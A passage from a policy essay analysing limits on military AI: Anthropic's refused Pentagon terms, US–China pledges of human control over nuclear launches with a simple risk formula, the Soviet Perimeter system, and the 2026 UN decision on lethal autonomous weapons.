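Other suppliers have also seen the consequences of refusing. Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A company negotiating now knows this and may leave a restriction out from the start. Outsiders will then see no dispute and may never learn that the company considered the restriction. The public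 learned the details of Anthropic's terms largely because the talks failed.

Anthropic's refusal to allow autonomous weapons may not last as long as its refusal to allow domestic surveillance. Amodei said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's models are not reliable enough to power them. That objection weakens as models improve, and such conditional wording is one sign of hedging. The company opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and better models would not weaken that objection because they would only make the surveillance more effective.

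It is also unclear whether the disputed term was preventing anything in 2026. The Congressional Research Service reported in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's dispute was mainly about who would decide on such use later.

The term has held as a limit on what Anthropic sells, but it is a weak limit on the American armed forces, because they can change supplier in months and punish the one that refused. A law against particular uses would be stronger, since it would bind them whichever model they bought.

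### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, two months before Joe Biden left office, he and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation was a sentence in the two governments' accounts of the conversation, which did not define "control" or provide for inspections or penalties.

The United States already had a similar policy. The government's 2022 review of its nuclear forces promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. The Senate committee's draft would go further by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch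 or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Neither country can check the other's promise. An American inspector would need access to China's most secret command systems to confirm that no software could order a launch, and China would never allow it. This restraint looks at least as bad as the others on the first three questions, because outsiders would be unlikely to detect a breach and might learn of one only after a launch.

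But neither leader has much reason to break it. Consider a government that could let a machine launch its weapons if an attack killed the people authorised to give the order. It does better by keeping human control if

e × H > s × B,

where e is the yearly chance that the machine launches by mistake and H is the harm from the war that follows. On the other side, s is the yearly chance of an attack that removes everyone able to order retaliation but leaves the weapons usable, and B is the value of being able to retaliate in that case, including any attacks this would deter.

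H is enormous, because the other side would probably fire back. A machine with a one in a thousand chance of a mistaken launch each year would have about a 3 per cent chance of causing one within 30 years (1 − 0.999³⁰). Meanwhile, s is small for a country with submarines hidden at sea and several people who can take over command. Rulers also have a personal reason for caution, because letting a machine start a nuclear war means giving up their most important decision.

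The formula does not include the rival's compliance. If China secretly automated its launches, the United States would face a greater danger of accidental war, but it could not reduce that danger by automating its own. The reverse holds in Gan's model of an AI pause, where each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If both sides would keep a restraint without an agreement, they need little verification, and the promise mainly reassures each side that the other has reached the same conclusion.

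The Soviet Union's Perimeter system offers some historical support for this. The Soviet government greatly feared a surprise attack on its leaders, and it built Perimeter so that it could retaliate after losing them. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the designers considered a fully automatic version but, despite this fear, settled on one in which a small crew of officers in a bunker would make the final decision.

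Not everyone agrees that the risk of error outweighs the risk of attack. In 2019 two American nuclear specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster missiles were leaving presidents too little time to decide, and that the United States should consider an automated response system based on AI. In the formula, they think s is large and growing. The usual reply is that a country with hidden submarines can retaliate days later, so it does not have to decide in minutes. If new sensors made submarines easy to find, both that reply and the restraint would weaken. A country with few weapons and no secure submarines already has more reason to automate than the United States does.

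The promise covers only the decision itself, but software can shape that decision by identifying an attack, estimating its size and recommending a response. A president with even less time than Russian officers had in the 1995 rocket scare might simply accept the software's advice, much as most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. The Senate draft leaves these uses largely unrestricted because it omits a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed separately.

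The narrow requirement that a person give the order to launch will probably last. It is in each government's own interest, and removing it would mean redesigning and testing the most closely guarded equipment a state owns. It is far less certain that this person will exercise much judgement, because each side gains something from faster analysis and better warning.

### The UN decision of November 2026

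Governments have been discussing common rules for other autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. On 21 November 2026 they agreed that a group of government experts should draw up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028.

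Countries at the UN arms conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Some objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "elaborate". The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate, while the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant step forward.

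Governments have postponed choosing between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the experts finish drafting. They must also decide which weapons to forbid and which only to regulate, and they disagree about what human control means. At the experts' session in March, several states wanted binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

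A voluntary framework might change little. The United States issued a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024, but the Pentagon could still rewrite its own directive. A binding protocol would make a breach more politically damaging, though the consensus rule lets the countries with the most advanced weapons veto its contents.

What a ban covers will matter as much as its legal form. Compliance with a rule that an operator must select every target would depend on settings that outsiders cannot see, and jamming would give armies a reason to break the rule from the first day of a war, because it can cut operators off from their weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people, which Stop Killer Robots wants, would be somewhat more likely to hold. Inspectors or journalists could sometimes recognise such a weapon from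 its sensors, software or victims, and armies could still use automation against missiles, drones and vehicles, where they have the most to gain from it.
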